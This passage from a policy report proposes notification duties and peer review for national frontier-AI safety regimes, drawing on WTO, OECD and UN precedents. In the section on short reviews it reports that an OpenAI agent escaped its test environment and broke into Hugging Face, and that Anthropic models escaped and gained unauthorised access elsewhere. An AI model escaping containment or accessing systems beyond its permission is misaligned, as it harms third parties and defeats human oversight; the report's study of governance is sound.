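The ministry replies on 30 December. It adds a clause that keeps a model covered if it has exceeded the warning level, however few operations its developer used. It confirms that further training counts and writes this into the draft. It promises to pass on any incident it learns about but concedes that developers of smaller models would no longer have to report incidents to the ministry. It rejects 3 × 10^26 because that would remove only two of the 12 models from its workload.

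State A therefore loosens its rule but adds one real safeguard and one clarification that it might not have added otherwise. By WTO standards this would be a good result, since governments seldom abandon a measure they care about in response to committee questions.

The new clause also has a gap. It covers the model the ministry has already tested, but the developer of the next model of that size would not have to test it, so nobody would know whether that model exceeded the warning level. So that another government could point this out before adoption, the ministry should notify any substantial revision of the draft, with a shorter second comment period of perhaps 20 days. Mercojuris' *Los miembros examinan normas sobre tecnología, abordan 70 preocupaciones comerciales* reports that WTO members have adopted guidance on updating notifications when they amend or adopt a draft.

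### What can stay secret

Trade secrets are a weak reason not to notify a draft law, because the government will have to publish the law anyway. They matter more for test results and counts of models. State A withholds the developers' names, but in a country with a single frontier developer, any figure about models would identify that developer. In that case, the ministry could give the figure only to other governments, in a confidential annex.

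National security is harder to handle because governments can invoke it to avoid discussion. In one WTO case, India argued that its telecommunications rules fell outside the agreement because their purpose was national security. The United States answered that the agreement lists national security among the legitimate aims of a technical regulation, so the rules were still covered. The frontier AI text could settle this in advance by letting a state withhold a measure's content while requiring it to disclose that the measure exists. A ministry that exempted military models would report the defence exemption and the law behind it, and leave the rest blank.

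This compromise rests on the judgement that states building military models are unlikely to accept a stricter duty. The defence exemption would still cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI, and without published limits it would leave other governments as uncertain as the classified American rules on the ABM Treaty left the Soviet Union.

### Incidents cannot wait 60 days

Leading developers released at least four models between 1 October and 30 November 2026, while State A's comment period would have been open. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the middle of that month.

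The delay does little harm in State A's case, because the old threshold stays in force during the comment period and still covers any of the four models that exceed 10^26 operations. But if State A were lowering its threshold to cover more models, developers could release all four during a 60-day wait, before the stricter rule applied. Under the rules in the table above, a state may therefore tighten its rules first and notify on the same day, as WTO members may do with urgent technical regulations. Other states could still comment afterwards, and a state that had tightened too far could amend the rule.

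Incidents need even faster notification. How quickly a government can notify other states depends on domestic law, because it usually learns of an incident from the developer. If a government had 72 hours on top of California's 15 days for developers, other states would hear of most incidents within 18 days of their discovery. When lives are at risk, the developer and the government would each have 24 hours, so other states would hear within two days. A government can easily meet its deadline only if the first notice is short. The notice would give the type of incident, whether people abroad can use the model, what the government has done, and what it advises others to do. A full report could follow within 60 days.

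Each state would notify the others of any incident its own law treats as serious, and of any case in which it ordered a developer to suspend or change a model. The trigger should not depend on a shared definition of an incident, since one state may count thefts of model weights that another, such as California, leaves out. When the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, no summit text required it to explain the danger to other governments, some of whose citizens may have been using the model.

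A government may fear that notifying others of an incident will incriminate it or the developer. The WTO's legal protection for subsidy notifications still lets a rival use the information in a dispute. For incidents, states could go further and agree not to use a notification as evidence against the notifying state or the developer, though they could still use facts they found independently. The first notice could also leave out the company's name, unless other governments need it to protect people.

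Some protection of this kind seems necessary, but it could be abused. A developer might rush to report a failure that prosecutors were about to discover, hoping to complicate the case. The protection should therefore cover only the document and lapse if the report is knowingly false. How much protection governments need before they will report is a matter of judgement, because the WTO's filing record concerns subsidies, which are much less embarrassing than a stolen model.

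Other governments may find out about an incident even if a state doesn't report it, since developers sell the same models in many countries. A state gains less from staying quiet if it knows that a foreign regulator could report the incident first.

### Would it only produce paperwork?

Nobody has shown that WTO members changed their subsidies because they had to report them, so a critic could reasonably expect little from a similar duty for AI. But the burden would be light. If 30 states with frontier AI rules each filed one annual report and two notices of changes a year, and 60 other states each filed a one-line notice that they had nothing to report, the total would be 150 documents. That is about 3 percent of the 5,206 notifications that WTO members sent about technical barriers in 2025. Incident reports would add to the total, but other governments need those most.

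If states had to report the outcome of each draft, the duty's effect would be easier to measure than at the WTO. When State A adopts its amendment, it would send the final text, mark every difference from the notified draft and say which comments led to a change. Researchers could then compare how often drafts changed with and without questions from other governments. The comparison would be imperfect because governments would choose which drafts to question, and some states would credit foreign comments out of politeness.

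The state that asked a question should decide whether the reply settles it. In its latest count, the WTO's Goods Council began to rely only on the members that had raised a concern to judge whether it was resolved. The number of concerns reported as fully or partly resolved fell from 108 in May 2026 to 85 of 241 at the end of October, according to the WTO. Even the lower figure is not a count of the measures that changed, so the marked-up text matters more than the "resolved" label.

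A notification duty would have the least effect when a government has decided to loosen its rules openly and does not mind criticism. It would have more effect when officials have overlooked something, as State A's ministry did with further training, or when a change is so technical that nobody abroad would otherwise notice it in time.

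## A peer review for national AI safety regimes and summit promises

A ministry writes its own notifications, so it can leave out anything embarrassing. In a peer review, officials from other governments can ask about the gaps. How much they learn depends on choices governments make before the first review. Most evidence on those choices comes from bribery, trade, trafficking and epidemics, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

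### Law, practice or results

Examiners can look at a state's laws, at how its officials apply them, or at whether AI became safer. Laws are the easiest to check but the least informative. Under the OECD's bribery convention, recorded bribery fell only after Phase 3, which examined prosecutions and began 13 years after the convention. Examiners of AI regimes can't wait that long, so they should read the law before they travel and spend the visit on how officials apply it.

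A peer review that examined only statutes would give Britain almost no credit and would miss the work of its AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, although no law lets it demand access to them.

American practice is harder to judge from documents. The advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to match the risks. A presidential order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order gives no purpose for those 30 days beyond deciding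 whether it covers the model, so an examiner would have to ask what officials did with the time.

Safety outcomes are a poor basis for judging a single state. Developers sell the same model in dozens of countries, so an accident in one country may reflect a regulator's failure in another. Examiners should record serious incidents and how officials handled them, but should not rank states by the number of incidents.

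### Examiners and their access

OECD bribery reviews use experts from two other states, supported by a secretariat. For AI, at least one of the two should come from a body that has tested frontier models, and few governments have one. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of an international network of such bodies: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, but Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) notes that the government has yet to settle its mandate or what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. The other examiner could be a regulator or lawyer from any participating state. This would also let governments without an institute learn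 how one works.

The examiners need the regulator's files more than the models. They should see each request for a model, the date it arrived, the test report, the release date and the incident log. They should also be able to interview developers without officials in the room.

A review that depended on testing models could fail suddenly if developers withheld them. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to confirm the systems were secure before partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI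 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration reversed its request in October, 17 days after the request became public (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). If developers can turn away an institute as well connected as Britain's, they can do the same to a visiting examiner from Kenya or Canada.

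### The text and its publication

The UN anti-corruption review gives states more control over the published text than the OECD's "consensus minus one" rule does. Bao and Hall explain that governments settled their dispute over openness by making publication mandatory, but only once all parties had agreed on the wording. A state that dislikes a finding can therefore hold out for softer wording.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour removing the veto. Participants rated the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group as more authoritative than the OECD's, even though the Council of Europe's group needs the state's consent to publish in full. The stronger reason to remove the veto is political, because governments in rival blocs will protect their friends. A majority of the participating states should therefore be able to adopt the examiners' text, and the reviewed state could attach a reply to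 the findings.

Officials are easier to persuade in private, so the discussion should stay closed and only the report should be public. The report should leave out sensitive details, which could go in a confidential annex for participating states. In the AI Security Institute's summary of work across the network, Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as data on biological or cyber risks.

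### Labels, deadlines and penalties

The trafficking reports are the best evidence for grading states, and most of their effect seems to have come from the bad labels. An AI review could therefore publish a list of states that have left a priority recommendation undone for two years and give no grade to the rest. That would keep most of the pressure without giving governments top marks to advertise.

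Because the trafficking grades took about two years to show a clear effect, AI reviewers could ask for a written report after 12 months and return after 24. They should measure progress against all the original recommendations, not only those still outstanding.

Delegates to the anti-bribery reviews told Jongen that they feared repeat reviews more than criticism, so a repeat within six months is a sensible first penalty. After that, the state could lose access to other states' confidential annexes. The last penalty could be a public warning to governments that buy the country's AI services, modelled on the threat against British companies that preceded the Bribery Act. Nobody has tried any of these penalties in AI policy.

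Governments can commit to a review before they settle the whole procedure. The UN Convention against Corruption of 2003 required a review without describing it, and Bao and Hall trace how the parties agreed on the procedure at Doha in 2009. A summit could likewise adopt one sentence promising a review. Six years would be far too long for AI, so the same sentence should set a deadline of, say, one year for agreeing on the procedure.

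### From a summit sentence to questions

Vague promises can still be reviewed. The African Union's peer review assesses aims as broad as political stability and sustainable development, using 91 indicators by Bao and Hall's count.

The Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report to "facilitate a shared science-based understanding of the risks associated with frontier AI" (quoted in Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). No government could fail to meet that aim as worded, but three of its words imply things a government would have to do. "Science-based" implies that somebody collects evidence, "shared" that they pass it on, and "understanding" that officials use it.

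| Word | Question about the past two years | Proof | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-based | Did a public body test a frontier model itself? | Dated test report | Yes |
| Science-based | Did it receive every model it asked for before release? | Log of requests and replies | No |
| Science-based | Could it have obtained a model by law if the developer refused? | The statute | No |
| Shared | Did it run a test jointly with another government? | Published results | Yes |
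| Shared | Did it publish tools that other governments can use? | The tools | Yes |
| Shared | Did it pass findings to a signatory outside the network, such as China? | Letters or minutes | Examiners must ask |
| Understanding | Did a minister cite a test result as the reason for a decision? | The decision | Examiners must ask |

The answer on joint testing is yes because Britain, with Singapore and Japan, led an exercise on AI agents (Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The answer on tools is yes because several other national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The British institute's findings were meant for "friends and competitors alike", according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, so the question about China need not be seen as unfriendly.

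Britain could fairly object to the question about the statute, because it never promised to give its institute legal powers. A "no" should therefore count against a state only when it means the state has not done what the sentence describes. The report should include the other answers as information.

Two teams should score the same state separately before anyone uses the list, because yes-or-no questions still left room for disagreement over the White House commitments. The last question in the table would probably cause the most disagreement, because ministers cite many reasons for a decision. Governments will also try to agree on easy questions. One remedy is to replace a question once every state has answered yes to it.

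### How many reviews a year

Reviewing thirty states every two years would take 15 reviews a year. The WTO completed 14 to 20 a year, so that pace is feasible, but the WTO fell behind its own schedule.

| Who is reviewed, and how often | Reviews a year |
|---|---|
| 30 states, every two years | 15 |
| 8 states with major developers or regulators every two years, 22 others every four | 9.5 |
| 12 members (the signatories of the Seoul declaration and China), every two years | 6 |
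| All 193 UN members, every two years | 96.5 |

If two people worked full time on each AI review for nine months, as on the WTO's model, 15 reviews a year would need 15 × 2 × 0.75 = 22.5 full-time staff. An international organisation could afford that, but examiners who understand model testing will be harder to hire than trade economists.

The pool of examiners is the tighter limit. With two examining states per review, the reviews would need 30 teams a year, or three from each of the ten network members if they supplied them all. If each team sent two experts for four weeks, each institute would lose 24 weeks of expert time a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the British institute must already avoid overstretching its technical staff, and a smaller institute would feel the loss more. Pairing each institute with a regulator from elsewhere would halve this to 12 weeks.

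### Short reviews after an event

AI could change a lot in the two years between reviews. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. That is 3.4 to 6 doublings in two years, so agents could handle tasks 11 to 64 times as long at the second review as at the first. At the pace of October and November 2026, leading developers would release about 48 models between two reviews of the same state.

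The dispute over British testing began and ended within 17 days. A regular review would have reached it months or years later, when the officials involved might have changed jobs. Short reviews could cover such events while people still remember them.

| Trigger | Example from 2026 | What examiners would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A serious incident that harms outsiders | An OpenAI agent's breach of Hugging Face in July | When did the government learn of it, and from whom? |
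| A government stops a model or its testing | The White House request in September | Which tests did not happen, and did any of those models come out anyway? |
| A state delays or loosens its rules | The EU's 16-month delay of its duties for high-risk AI | Does the delay exempt any frontier model? |

*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, in the first case, the agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also escaped and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. A short review would have let other governments ask about both incidents at once. The EU case would close quickly, because the delay does not affect its rules for the most powerful models.

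Five participating states, or the secretariat, could request a short review. The examiners from the last full review would send written questions, hold one meeting by video and publish a few pages within 60 days. Limiting each state to two short reviews a year would stop rivals from using them as harassment. If a short review takes a tenth of the work of a full one, ten short reviews a year would add the work of one full review.

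### Possible hosts

| Host | Members | American and Chinese involvement | Experience of reviewing states | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries, with others admitted to some groups | US is a member; China is not | Bribery, economic and environmental reviews | Existing secretariat |
| Network of national institutes | 10 | US is a member; China is not | None; joint tests of models | Borrowed from the institutes |
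| Parties to the Council of Europe convention | None until the treaty is in force | US helped draft it; China did not | The Council runs anti-corruption reviews | Existing secretariat |
| UN dialogue on AI | All 193 UN members | Both are members | None in this forum | No new regular budget |

The network has the best examiners but has been moving away from this kind of work. Its members dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). CAISI, the American institute, will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency (NIST, 2026). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice. Institutes that need one another's goodwill for joint tests may not want to publicly criticize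 one another's governments.

Only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe's convention so far. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), 11 countries outside the Council helped draft it, including Japan, Canada and the United States, so its membership could eventually be wide. But it is about human rights, and the United States has just left the Council's anti-corruption reviews.

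Nearly every country belongs to the UN, and 163 sent delegations to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026)). The Dialogue meets for two days a year and does not negotiate texts (Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate covers only one more session. That session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities (Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026)). The UN's scientific panel will not fill the gap, because its co-chairs decline to make policy recommendations. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN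 Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting all countries beyond "the lowest common denominator".

The OECD is the best place to start. It already has procedures for peer review, its bribery group includes eight countries outside the OECD, and it runs the Hiroshima reporting scheme for AI developers. Pouget and colleagues, who compared possible hosts for a scientific report on AI risks, also credited the OECD with a strong record of similar work but called it somewhat exclusive. Political support is uncertain too, since Tanner and colleagues found no mention of the Hiroshima process in the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June 2026, a month after its new reporting form came out. The network could supply the examiners, and countries that have no institute could join a discussion of the year's findings at the UN dialogue.

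### What others have proposed

Most published proposals either go further than peer review or stop short of it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to monitor national regimes. Only states with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. The agency would grow out of the institutes' network and the summits. It would start with model evaluations, then agree safeguards, check compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres.

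Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which the network of institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development. Camelli and de Mooij want the UN dialogue to produce a common framework for evaluating frontier models and templates for countries to recognise one another's rules. Their plan would make peer review easier by giving examiners a shared standard, but it does not provide for inspections.

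*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three options for membership in standards work: the signatories of the Seoul declaration, those signatories plus China, or the whole world. The second option suits peer review best because it needs only six reviews a year and would include the two countries with most of the computing power. It would be much harder to persuade China to accept visits from American allies, and the United States to accept visits from countries friendly to China, than to schedule the reviews.

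### If the United States or China stays out

The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, according to the UN panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues. A peer review that included neither country would cover around a tenth of that computing power. Both have reasons to stay out of it. The US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, according to CSIS. China is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, agreed to establish in July 2026.

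Examiners could still review a state that stayed out by using public documents, much as the Financial Action Task Force lists countries outside its membership. Without a visit, they would learn mostly what the state's laws say, and little about how they are applied. For the United States, they might also ask California and New York, whose regulators will hold incident reports, to answer a voluntary questionnaire. Even if the United States and China both stayed out, participating states would learn from their own reviews, since most of them use American or Chinese models and need to know what their own institutes can do about those models.

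A powerful state that takes part may still depart from its commitments, as the United States did on foreign bribery. Examiners have no good way to prevent this. Their best chance of influencing that state is through domestic readers, such as the 26 founding members of the new AI safety caucus in the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans. But members of Congress made almost no use of the WTO's reviews of China, so examiners should write a short summary that a legislator could quote.

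### Development could move elsewhere

The leakage seen among foreign firms in Vietnam could also weaken AI rules, but fewer outsiders are ready to step in. Belfield counts only five to ten companies at the frontier and says that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three firms. Training a frontier model also requires a huge data centre, chips and electricity, whereas paying a bribe requires only some cash.

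Customers can move more easily than developers. Some companies already turn to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, according to participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If tests delayed a closed model by three months and nobody else slowed down, its developer would keep a lead of only one to four months. A six-month delay could eliminate the lead.

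States can limit this by applying their rules to every model sold in their market, wherever the developer trained it. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that British law needs international reach because developers are scattered and models cross borders easily. A peer review could check whether a regulator applies its rules to foreign developers as strictly as to domestic ones. The review could do little about a model that anyone can download. Belfield's condition on chip imports would discourage countries from hosting developers outside the regime, but only if the countries that make the chips enforced it.

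### Secret models and false reassurance

Governments keep some of the most important information secret even from allies. The American order of June 2026 uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so foreign examiners might not learn which models the scheme applies to. They could still ask how many there are, how many of them government testers examined before release, and whether any test delayed a release. If officials refuse to answer, the report should record the refusal.

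Examiners who check files can't tell whether the files are accurate. A regulator may have honestly tested a model that the developer later changed, or may not know about a more capable model that the company uses internally.

The worst outcome would be for a state to use a favorable report to defend a weak regime. Evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and peer review is less direct evidence because it examines the people who run the evaluations. A report should therefore never conclude that a regime is "adequate". It should open with the questions that officials did not answer, give the date of its most recent evidence, and lapse when the state changes its rules or after two years. Ministers will still quote the most favorable sentence, so the secretariat should write the press release without input from the reviewed state.

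Making chip imports conditional on certification would worsen this problem. Once billions of dollars depended on passing, governments would lobby examiners to approve their allies.

### Where governments would need inspectors

Peer review suits questions that regulators can answer from their own records, such as how many staff they have, when they received a model, and what they did after an incident. Other questions need someone with a right to enter a building or examine a chip:

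- Did a company train a large model without declaring it?
- Is the model on sale the one that testers examined?
- Could a foreign intelligence service steal the weights?
- Have all the companies that agreed to pause actually stopped?

The last question matters most for a joint pause, because Anthropic and OpenAI say they would stop only if their rivals verifiably stopped too, and a report every two years could not assure them of that.

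Belfield describes how auditors could find undeclared training by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with a hidden training run, but the auditors learn nothing about what it is computing. The sample can be small. If a hidden run occupies 5 percent of the chips, the chance that 60 random challenges all miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. If it occupies 1 percent, auditors need about 300 challenges for the same confidence.

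The method works only on data centres that the auditors know about, and it assumes that dangerous models need many chips in one place. Belfield accepts that the case for his agency would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites. Peer reviewers could help with the first limit by asking each government for its list of large data centres and comparing it with electricity records and chip sales. This would give inspectors a starting list and some idea of which governments had left sites off it.
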